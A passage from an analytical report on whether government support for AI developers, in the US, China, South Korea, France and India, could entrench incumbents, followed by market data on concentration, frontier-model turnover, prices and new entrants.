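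OpenAI would give these shares away, so the plan would not bring it any money for data centres or a price war. The danger to competition is that the government would gain a financial interest in OpenAI's success. A new rule that cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent would cost the fund about $4.3 billion. If several leading developers had contributed shares, the fund would lose little when a customer moved from one of them to another, but more when a customer moved to a newcomer in which it had no stake. Officials would then have a financial reason to protect the established companies as a group, even if they had no favourite among them.

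Congress could reduce this problem by requiring every developer above a certain size to contribute, so that the fund would eventually own part of any successful challenger. It could also make the fund's shares non-voting. Unlike the government's special rights in U.S. Steel, a 5 per cent holding would not by itself let officials decide anything. The influence claim therefore depends more on a stake's terms than on its size.

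The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) links the talks to rising political pressure, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) mentions scrutiny of the misuse of advanced models and of whether Americans would benefit from the industry's huge valuations. Shortly before the offer, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT 5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI might have offered shares partly to improve its relations with officials, in which case the government had leverage over the company before owning any of it. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) also raises the problem of regulatory conflicts, since the government would profit from a company whose products it reviews.

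The July reports describe early talks that had not produced an agreement, and a deal on this scale would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic has reportedly held preliminary talks too, but it was unclear in July whether it or any other rival supported OpenAI's plan. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A stock market listing would put a daily price on any government stake and give the company another source of private money, which would make it less dependent on the state.

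### Defence contracts

In June 2025, the Department of Defense awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and administrative work. In July it made awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Together the four could receive up to $800 million, less than 0.25 per cent of what five large technology companies invested in AI and data centres that year. But when the department signed OpenAI's agreement, it set aside just under $2 million, about 1 per cent of the ceiling.

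These sums are too small to keep a developer in business or drive out its rivals. The department also chose four firms, including xAI, which was only two years old. That choice suggests officials were not trying to protect the most established suppliers. But xAI already had a famous owner and billions of dollars from investors, so its selection is weak evidence of an ordinary start-up's chances.

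The production contracts that follow the prototypes could matter much more. American law lets the department award one without a new competition to a company that successfully completes this kind of agreement, as long as the original award was competitive. NASA's cargo programme was similar in that the delivery contracts were worth several times the development money. A developer that was not ready in the summer of 2025 could find that the department has already chosen its suppliers for later production work.

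Security rules add to this advantage. Before a model can run on a classified network, officials have to approve the software and the data centre behind it, which takes time and specialised staff. An approved developer can start new work while a firm with a better model waits for approval. Protecting secrets would cause this delay even if the department had no wish to favour anyone, but the department could shorten it by starting the approval process for promising newcomers before they win a contract.

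In December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, which offers AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. The site began with Google's Gemini, and within a few months the department had arranged to add models from xAI and OpenAI. The department fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, less than a year after choosing it. These changes make it hard to argue that the 2025 awards secured any firm's place, although all the site's suppliers were among the four firms that received those awards.

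### Cut-price deals for civilian agencies

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government, added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its main list of products that agencies can buy on agreed terms. It then announced discounts. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a year of access for $1, Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for access until March 2027. Meta's Llama models were already free to download, so the GSA arranged only to make them easier for agencies to use.

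At these prices, the developers are subsidising the government, presumably hoping to recover the money later through renewals or the prestige of having federal customers. For an agency with 10,000 employees, a year's access at a normal price of $30 a month each would cost $3.6 million, and the developer gives up nearly all of that to win the agency's business. Google can easily afford such an offer, but a small developer that depends on sales cannot match it many times.

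Whether the discounts lock agencies in will depend on the renewals. During the discounted year, staff learn one product and programmers connect it to the agency's files. If moving to a competitor would then cost the agency $1.5 million, the existing supplier can charge up to $1.5 million more than an equally good rival and keep the contract. The discounted contracts are the kind of early orders that can tip a market in Arthur's model, although a federal agency can still switch later.

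In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, told them to guard against depending on a single AI supplier. Their contracts should, for example, make prices clear and provide for moving data and models to another company. The GSA also opened a site, USAi, where agencies can try models from several developers side by side. Changing supplier should be fairly cheap for an agency that follows the rules and uses more than one model, but probably not for one that lets a single developer build all its software around a $1 chatbot.

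It is also debatable whether the GSA was selecting anyone. Its list is open to any company that meets the requirements, and the developers themselves offered the biggest discounts. Private buyers get introductory prices too, but a single federal negotiation can reach hundreds of agencies, so a newcomer without such a deal may have to approach those agencies one by one.

### The Genesis Mission and federal land

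In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific research with AI. The department runs 17 national laboratories, with some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of experimental data in fields such as nuclear physics and materials. The plan is to combine the supercomputers and data into one platform, train models on the data, and use AI agents to test ideas and run experiments.

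The following month, 24 organisations signed memoranda of understanding with the department. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, along with younger companies such as Periodic Labs, which had launched publicly only months earlier. Such a memorandum is a statement of intent and normally provides no funding. That December, the department announced about $320 million in early spending, much of it for work led by its own laboratories, so developers are not receiving large sums through the programme.

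The partners may gain more from the data. In China, companies that worked for police agencies with more surveillance cameras went on to write more commercial software. Laboratory results could have a similar effect on models for chemistry or engineering, where public text is a poor substitute for experiments. If all the partners can use the same data on the same terms, none gains much advantage over the others, though all might gain one over firms outside the group. A developer with sole access to fifty years of results on reactor materials, for example, could build a product that nobody else could copy. The conditions for using the data are therefore a better guide to lock-in than the number of partners or the budget.

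The department is also offering federal land for AI data centres and new power plants. In July 2025, it chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and it later invited companies to propose projects. The companies are to pay for construction. Using federal land can save them a long search for a large site near power lines. Some of these sites have housed nuclear facilities for decades, which may make it easier to build reactors there.

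A lease on federal land excludes other companies in a way that an export designation does not, because two companies cannot build on the same plot. A lease can also last for decades. But the four sites are a small part of a national boom in data-centre construction, and a data-centre company can rent space to several AI developers. The risk of lock-in would be greater if electricity became too scarce for developers to expand elsewhere, and if one developer occupied most of the federal sites.

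Faster permits favour big projects more directly. A presidential order from the same month gives priority to data centres that have at least $500 million in committed investment or need more than 100 megawatts of additional power. A small developer can benefit by renting space in one of these data centres, but it cannot get faster permits under the order to build a small one of its own. The order is not restricted to named companies, so it is not selection in the strict sense, but few companies can use it.

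### Loan guarantees and rescue

The argument over guarantees began in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal backstop that would let the company borrow more against its equipment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its revenue was running at around $20 billion a year, so investors had good reason to ask who would bear the losses if sales fell short.

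David Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said the company had discussed guarantees only for American chip factories, as part of a broader government effort.

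Sacks's reply contains a good test of whether a rescue makes sense, which is whether customers can move to another developer. If they can, the government can let a failed company go bankrupt and let someone else buy its data centres. It has a stronger reason to intervene if one developer has become essential to defence or to a large part of the economy, so lock-in can lead to a guarantee as well as result from one.

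A promise not to rescue anyone is also hard to believe when the sums are large. Later in November 2025, Sacks cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. He was not proposing a bailout, but lenders could reasonably conclude that some future administration would intervene in a collapse. After the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave large banks better ratings than the banks' finances alone justified, because they expected governments to help. A similar sign that lenders expect a rescue in AI would be a developer borrowing at lower interest rates than equally risky companies that nobody expects the government to save.

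Even a modest guarantee would be worth far more than the defence awards. If the government guaranteed $200 billion of a developer's debt and this lowered the interest rate by two percentage points, the developer would save $4 billion a year. If the developer had a 10 per cent chance of failing, and lenders could then recover half the money by selling the equipment, the expected cost to taxpayers would be $10 billion. But taxpayers would most likely pay nothing, which would make the guarantee politically tempting. A developer that received one would have a large advantage over those that did not.

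OpenAI has also asked for help that other companies could use. In a letter to the White House in October 2025, it proposed extending a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and parts of the electricity grid. An eligible company building a $10 billion data centre would get a credit of $3.5 billion. The largest builders would receive the most money, but a newcomer with financing would get the same rate as OpenAI.

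The government already lends to some of the companies that supply AI with power. In November 2025, the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation Energy to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. It benefits if the loan brings the power sooner or makes the project less risky, but the federal money goes to Constellation, and other customers gain from the extra supply on the grid.

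### Which of these could entrench a developer

| Form of help | Firms chosen | Can newcomers enter? | Exclusive? | Size | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export programme | 19 leaders of 33 packages | Yes, more easily since 30 November | No | No fixed sum | None stated |
| Government shares (proposed) | "Leading" developers | Depends on who counts as leading | Possibly | $42.6 billion from OpenAI | None proposed |
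| Defence awards | Four | Only through later awards | No | Up to $800 million | July 2026 for OpenAI's prototype |
| Civilian discounts | Several | Yes, if they can match the prices | No | $1 or less per agency in the main deals | Mostly 2026 to 2027 |
| Genesis Mission | 24 partners at first | Yes, and some start-ups have | Depends on access to data | About $320 million in early spending | None set for the mission |
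| Federal sites | A few per site at most | Only with a great deal of money | Yes, for each plot | Private companies pay for construction | Long leases |
| Debt guarantee (disowned by OpenAI) | Unknown | Depends on the terms | Possibly | Potentially billions of dollars a year | Life of the loans |

The export programme is currently too broad to entrench a frontier developer at home, because officials can add packages without limit and rival packages can contain the same model. The 2025 defence awards are too small to entrench one financially. In both cases the danger is a later decision, such as offering cheap federal credit for designated exports or giving production contracts to the existing suppliers without competition.

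Guarantees for one or two named companies would pose the clearest threat, because they would greatly lower those companies' costs for years and would probably go to the firms whose failure officials feared most. The administration has rejected this form of help more firmly than any other. Government shareholdings are harder to judge. A fund without voting rights that took 5 per cent of every large developer might change little, but one that covered only today's leaders would give the government a reason to protect them.

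Of the existing programmes, purchasing deserves the closest attention. Officials have spread purchases across several developers, but have brought those developers into agencies and military networks at very low prices or through limited competitions. These deals will have lowered the cost of trying AI without closing the market if agencies test new models and switch when a better one appears. But if the same few companies win the full-price contracts mainly because their software is already installed, the discounts will have given them a lasting advantage.

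## How China, South Korea and other countries have chosen AI developers

China named its first AI champions in November 2017, nine years before the US government published its first list of export packages, so their results can already be assessed. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the Chinese developers whose models have since come closest to the best American ones, were not among those champions. South Korea began choosing developers in 2025 through a contest in which officials eliminate some every few months.

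### China's national team

China's Ministry of Science and Technology first picked Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, as Meng and Dai reported in *China recruits Baidu Alibaba and Tencent AI national team*. Each was to build an "open innovation platform" for one field and let smaller companies use it. According to DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance*, Baidu took autonomous driving, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision. The ten companies added in August 2019 included Huawei, Hikvision and Xiaomi, according to EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI*.

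Other companies could still apply, and a panel of experts assessed them. Officials hoped the platforms would help smaller firms keep up with the leaders and make it easier to agree on technical standards. The industry ministry planned to be more selective. It would choose at most three companies in each of 17 priority areas and give them "great support and promotion", according to the South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’*.

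DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023. In 2017 general-purpose chatbots barely existed, and none of the first five fields covered them. iFlytek's field was the closest, but its language models have attracted far less attention than DeepSeek's. Officials chose Alibaba to work on smart cities, but it now also makes some of the world's most widely used open-weight language models.

Some members also had problems unrelated to the programme. In 2019, the US government restricted sales of American technology to six of the 15, including Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek, so the members' record is a poor guide to how much membership helped them. But membership did not let the established companies keep newcomers out when the technology changed, which is evidence against the lock-in claim for mild forms of selection like this one.

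The older companies still share in the newcomers' success. Tencent is one of DeepSeek's two largest outside investors, and both Alibaba and Tencent own shares in Moonshot.

### Money that followed success

DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for cheap models that rivalled American ones. It had long refused outside capital and relied on the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). In 2026 it sought outside investment to pay for computing power and better staff benefits. The first round closed in June, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and valuing the company at over $50 billion, according to Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026).

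State investors supplied only 2 per cent of that round. In the second round, in October, they supplied about 27 per cent of 105.5 billion yuan. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. Company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that the investment vehicle for the second round owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. If all the investors paid the same price, the state's share of the company is a little under 5 per cent.

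The first round had unusual terms. Investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang controlled, give up their votes and hold their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. According to Eastmoney, the only exception was the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund. The fund's stake was about 0.28 per cent, too small to decide a vote. But Liang exempted it from terms he imposed on Tencent, which suggests that he valued the government's goodwill or did not feel free to refuse the government.

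It is less clear whether state investors backed Moonshot before or after it built a leading model. In July 2026, the company released Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That month it raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation, after initially hoping to raise $1 billion to $2 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The national AI fund led the round. But another fund already held 11.76 per cent of Moonshot, and just over half of that fund's money came from the national social security fund and a Shenzhen city fund, according to 新浪网 (Sina) in *全明星股东阵营！* (2026). These two state funds therefore indirectly owned about 6 per cent of Moonshot, and they may have invested well before K3's release.

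The national AI fund has 60 billion yuan and can invest only in AI. Officials have never published a list of the companies it backs. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a count of state AI investments compiled from company records and news reports, found about 16 investments. After 21 months, the disclosed sums came to about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund. The companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot, the video-model developer Kling AI and iFlytek, which was on the original team, so the state is backing several competitors.

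So far this money has probably changed little for the leaders. Both companies could have raised billions without it, which weakens the claim that state funding locks in incumbents. The effect on a future challenger could be greater. Wency Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. DeepSeek avoided relying on state capital because its founder owned a hedge fund, but few founders do. If state funds now prefer companies that have already succeeded, an unknown start-up may have few other sources of funding.

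The stakes are also weak evidence for the influence claim, because China's rules on model content applied to DeepSeek when it had no state shareholders. Investments linked to the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, deserve more attention. The agency set up an investment fund with the finance ministry in 2017, and by Sina's count the fund has backed six large-model companies. Those companies answer to the same agency as both regulator and investor.

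### Computing power and export clearance

DeepSeek appears to be buying its computing power with investors' money. The October funding round was mainly for computing, and the company is reportedly building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). Some Chinese cities give start-ups vouchers that cut the cost of computing, but they generally offer them to many firms.

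Export clearance for AI models is newer. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and AI agents. Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that two start-ups, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had won approval for global use of their models, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026).

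The approval let DeepSeek and MiniMax continue what they were already doing. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the proposed controls would cover transferring a Chinese model abroad or running it on servers there, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source technology, so other developers may get approval just as quickly. If they do, DeepSeek and MiniMax gain no lasting advantage over Chinese rivals.

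Clearance gives officials leverage over Chinese developers, which have won foreign customers largely by letting them download open-weight models. A developer that needs permission to release its next model has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the ministry. Officials cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but those copies go out of date.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. The aim was a Korean model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Fifteen groups applied and the ministry chose five. It planned to test them about every six months and drop the weakest until two were left.

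| Date | Decision | Teams remaining |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | First selection | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud, NC AI |
| January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI eliminated | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| February 2026 | Motif Technologies added | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif |
| August 2026 | Motif eliminated | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| February 2027 (planned) | One more team to go | Two finalists |

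The most valuable support is computing power. In the first stage, the government rented graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train models) for LG, Upstage and NC AI from SK Telecom and Naver, two other contestants that used their own chips. It also helped teams obtain training data. For the current stage, it is spending about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team on six months of GPU rental, according to Ahn's news report *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026).

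The January result surprised many Koreans, because Naver is the country's largest internet company. Officials decided that its model was not independent enough to count as Korean, because the component that read images used trained parameters from Alibaba. NC AI, which belongs to a large games company, lost on its overall score. The ministry had meant to drop only one team, so it opened a new competition for the empty place. Naver and NC AI declined to try again, and only two groups applied. Motif, a start-up with a small research staff, won the place.

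Motif came last overall and was eliminated after one round, even though its model outscored those of three rivals on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability. In August, Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, as Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

The scoring system explains how this could happen. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, with 25 from the index and 15 from a test by a Korean government agency. Experts' judgements counted for 35 points and users' for 25. If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth 2.5 points. A team could easily lose that much in the user tests, where first and last place were 5 points apart. Ahn quotes the vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that Motif's technology was world-class but that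 its model scored lower for usability and practical use.

There are reasonable arguments for scoring teams on more than benchmarks. Ministries and factories need software that their staff can use, and developers can game benchmarks. Some people had accused contestants of gaming them, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the wider scoring, because the ministry refused to publish each team's marks, saying they might be misread and harm the companies. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores, but it was still out of the contest in October.

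Being large did not guarantee a company a place. In January officials removed two large companies and kept Upstage, a start-up. Motif's later elimination might suggest a preference for big companies, since two of the three survivors belong to the LG and SK conglomerates, but Motif had also joined half a year late. Usability tests may still favour companies with experience of selling to the public, even if nobody intends them to.

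The contest's main weakness is that its goal has changed. Officials acknowledge that the 95 per cent target has become harder to reach as foreign models improve, and now hope to bring the Korean models closer to the open-weight models used around the world. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that they also plan to start a separate frontier AI programme in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). That is nearly 40 times what the government is spending on GPUs for all three teams in the current stage.

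Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the older project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goals first and avoid paying twice for things like datasets.

How firms enter the new programme will matter more for lock-in than the February result. The government is considering incentives for finalists to join it. If it reserved places for them, three rounds of fairly small awards would decide who could compete for a very large one, as could happen with the Pentagon's prototype agreements. Naver and Motif would then be shut out because of how their models compared in 2026. Nam reports that officials have also considered a special-purpose company to build the frontier model. This could end the competition altogether, but the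 ministry had not decided on it by the end of September.

### Backing one company in France and a dozen in India

France has backed Mistral through its state investment bank, Bpifrance, but has never held a contest to choose a national developer. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and Bpifrance joined its first funding round, which raised €105 million that June. Bpifrance invested again in September 2025, when Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Most of the new money, €1.3 billion, came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines.

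Political support may have helped Mistral more than the state's money did. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Mistral had lobbied against such rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders. The lobbying fits Stigler's theory of regulation, although lighter rules would also have helped Mistral's European rivals. President Macron later urged the public to use Mistral's chatbot, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use the company's models.

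Mistral is still much less dependent on the state than CII was under Plan Calcul. It sells to private customers in many countries, and its largest outside investor is foreign. If the French government withdrew its support, Mistral would lose some contracts and powerful political backing, but it would probably stay in business.

India has spread its support more widely. In March 2024, its government approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. By September 2025, it had received more than 500 proposals and chosen 12 teams to build Indian models. It also subsidises a pool of about 38,000 GPUs, which other start-ups and researchers can rent for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

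The awards are very unequal. India promised Sarvam AI, the first team chosen, 4,096 high-end GPUs for six months. In February 2026, Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters, while Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion. Size is a crude measure, and a smaller model may suit Indian languages and budgets better. But a government that divides a modest sum among many teams is unlikely to get a frontier model, and India could repeat the waste of China's shipbuilding programme.

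### Entry, testing and dependence

Of these forms of help, India's rented computing power is the easiest for a newcomer to get, because a company can use it without winning a competition. In China, companies could apply for a platform but had to persuade a ministry panel that they deserved it. South Korea reopened its contest only when a place fell vacant. France had no programme to apply for, so a second French developer would have had to win over investors and politicians by itself.

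Of the four countries, only South Korea has set a timetable for dropping firms, and officials have kept to it even when that meant dropping a well-known firm. In China, private investors do much of the testing of firms. State funds made most of their investment in DeepSeek after other investors had shown they would pay a high price for it. Officials therefore don't have to predict which technology will win, but this approach doesn't help companies that need support before they have results to show.

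Frequent tests also make firms more dependent on the government. Computing power worth 40 billion won is a small sum for LG or SK Telecom, but it may decide whether a start-up can train its next model, and the start-up has to satisfy the same ministry again within months. None of the Korean scoring categories concerns political opinions, and the ministry has shown no interest in them. But a government that did care about a model's answers could use a similar contest to put a lot of pressure on firms, especially if it kept the detailed marks secret.

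The Korean government offered Motif no special help after its elimination, beyond the right to apply to other programmes. Motif can still advertise the highest benchmark score of the four teams, so the contest may have helped it find customers.

### Fewer firms at home, more in the world

A government that backs a few AI developers can reduce competition in its own country and increase it everywhere else. Suppose a country has five small developers, and its businesses can also choose among four foreign ones. The government backs two of the five and the other three give up, so local businesses can choose from six developers instead of nine. If one of the two becomes good enough to export, customers in every other country have five choices instead of four. A ministry that may buy only domestic models is worse off, with two suppliers instead of five.

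The risk of lock-in therefore depends heavily on restrictions on buying foreign models. An ordinary Korean company can use an American or Chinese model if the national ones aren't good enough. The Korean army, and any public body that has to keep its data with a domestic supplier, may not be able to. These customers are the most exposed to lock-in, and they are also the ones that sovereign AI programmes are meant to serve.

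China provides the best evidence that additional countries can add serious competitors. K3's release set off a fall in technology shares, presumably because investors thought American developers would have to compete harder. But DeepSeek made its breakthrough without outside capital, so early state backing can't explain it. Mistral had state backing from its first funding round and sells abroad, although private investors supplied most of its money. It is too early to say whether South Korea's programme will add a competitor. The five original teams released open-weight models, but few customers outside Korea depend on them.

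New developers also don't change who makes the chips. DeepSeek, Mistral and the Korean and Indian teams have all relied on Nvidia's processors, so a country can have its own model and still be vulnerable to US export controls. China's proposed export controls would add a similar risk for foreign companies that run Chinese models on their own servers.

Having developers in several countries gives some protection against government influence on model values, because no government has leverage over all of them. An adult in Seoul who distrusts a Korean model's account of an election can ask a French or American model instead. But each government may still find it easy to pressure the few firms it supports at home, and a pupil whose school uses only the national model would have to wait until after class to consult another source.

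## Market data on whether AI incumbents are becoming harder to displace

DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the best American models without being on China's first list of champions, so newcomers have been able to catch up at least some of the time. Four measures help show whether this is getting harder: market share, turnover among the leading models, the price of a fixed level of ability, and successful entry by new firms. These measures can conflict. For example, prices may fall for years while the same three companies stay in front.

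### Market share

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual summary of market shares, is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so if the biggest of the four bought the smallest, the index would rise to 3,800. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

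For AI, the answer depends heavily on the market measured. Akimitsu's figure of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models suggests moderate concentration. Business spending looks much more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,770, and the remaining 12 per cent could add at most 144.

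Menlo's figures for 2023 were 50 per cent for OpenAI, 12 for Anthropic and 7 for Google. So OpenAI lost its lead within two years, which is hard to reconcile with lock-in. But the three companies' combined share rose from 69 to 88 per cent. Customers were willing to switch, mostly from one large developer to another. The estimates are a year old, come from an interested party and leave out consumers, who may switch less readily than businesses.

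Spending data also leave out models that people download for free. Suppose the four firms in the example account for all paid use, and free models from a fifth developer get a quarter as much use as the four firms' models combined. Measured by use, the shares become 32, 24, 16, 8 and 20 per cent, and the index falls from 3,000 to 2,320.

### Turnover among the leading models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eighteen models set a new overall record on it between March 2023 and June 2026. The lead passed between companies nine times, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro held it for only 23 days in late 2025, but all eighteen models came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

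The same three companies have stayed ahead since. Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on 11 November 2026, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts both at the top of the index. Which company leads also depends on the task. Jaeho Lee found that GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at mathematics but lost to it at programming (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

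The gap between these three companies and the best of the others is a better test of whether outsiders are catching up. Epoch's mid-August scores for each year are below.

| August | Best of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Best from any other developer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, 126.2 | Stable Beluga 2 (Stability AI), 116.8 | 9.4 |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), 129.0 | 1.0 |
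| 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Grok 4 (xAI), 146.9 | 3.1 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), 157.3 | 5.2 |

The gap nearly closed in 2024 and has since reopened. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the 2026 gap equaled a little over four months of progress. Many of these scores could be off by two or three points, so the widening is only suggestive. The closest outsider also changed every year, and eight developers were within ten points of the top in August 2026, up from seven a year earlier.

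*The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (Schneider and Mittelsteadt, 2023) predicted that open-source work, espionage and the movement of staff would make any lead in algorithms fleeting. This has proved roughly half right. Individual leads have been short, but the three companies keep producing new ones.

Meta's record shows that money does not guarantee a place among the leading AI companies. Meta was one point behind in August 2024, then released the disappointing Llama 4 in April 2025 and no other new model for a year. *Muse Spark* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, described Meta's next release as a return to the race, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By late November, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to the testing company's *Meta* page. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*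 (Voss, 2026) gives the leading score as 65. Meta's score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version of the model.

Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index, so scores from different months may not be comparable. The same model, the first Muse Spark, scored 52 in April but 43 on the version of the index used in August.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

List prices for AI models are a poor guide to competition because the models customers buy change from year to year. Comparing the price of the cheapest model at a fixed level of ability is more useful. The price per token (a word or fragment of a word) is also misleading, because models use very different numbers of tokens on the same job. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, adds that an AI agent may repeat a step dozens of times, with each failed attempt adding to the cost. Cost per completed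 task is therefore a better measure.

That cost has been falling quickly. In July 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task in the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of similar ability released four months earlier, cost $0.89. In November, Meta's Muse Ember scored one point lower than Muse Spark 1.3, but it cost $0.14 per task while Muse Spark 1.3 cost $2.39.

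Customers also have plenty of choice just below the frontier. Among models that scored between 59 and 61 in early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Meta's cost $0.55 a task, Google's $0.58, the cheapest from OpenAI $0.63 and one from the Chinese developer Zhipu $0.68. A customer unhappy with any of these companies could have switched to another for a difference of at most $0.13 a task.

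Customers have fewer alternatives to the most capable models, and those models have higher prices. PitchBook lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at $50 per million tokens of output in July, nearly twelve times the price of Muse Spark 1.1. Anthropic has since cut its prices too, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes $40 for Mythos 5's successor and for Fable 5.2. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think many tasks already cannot justify the cost of Fable 5.2, so a developer can lead on ability and still lose most of the market to cheaper models.

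Falling prices are strong evidence that incumbents do not yet have much power over ordinary customers, but weaker evidence about whether they will gain it later. Better chips and algorithms would lower costs even for a monopolist. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Meta as having become a low-cost competitor, and Meta can use its advertising profits to sustain low prices for longer than a start-up could.

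### New laboratories

Three companies that started in 2023 (xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot) were among the eight near the top in August 2026. xAI came within a point of the overall lead in July 2025, about two years after its launch. All three had unusual backing, xAI from Elon Musk, DeepSeek from a hedge fund, and Moonshot from some of China's largest technology companies.

No company founded since then had come as close by August 2026. The best-funded one in Epoch's data is Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati started in early 2025 and which raised about $2 billion before releasing a product. In July 2026 it released two models, the better of which scored 150, about what GPT-5 had scored eleven months earlier. That is impressive for a company less than eighteen months old, but it was still twelve points behind the leaders. Since xAI needed two years, it is too soon to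 tell whether new companies can no longer catch up or Thinking Machines simply started later.

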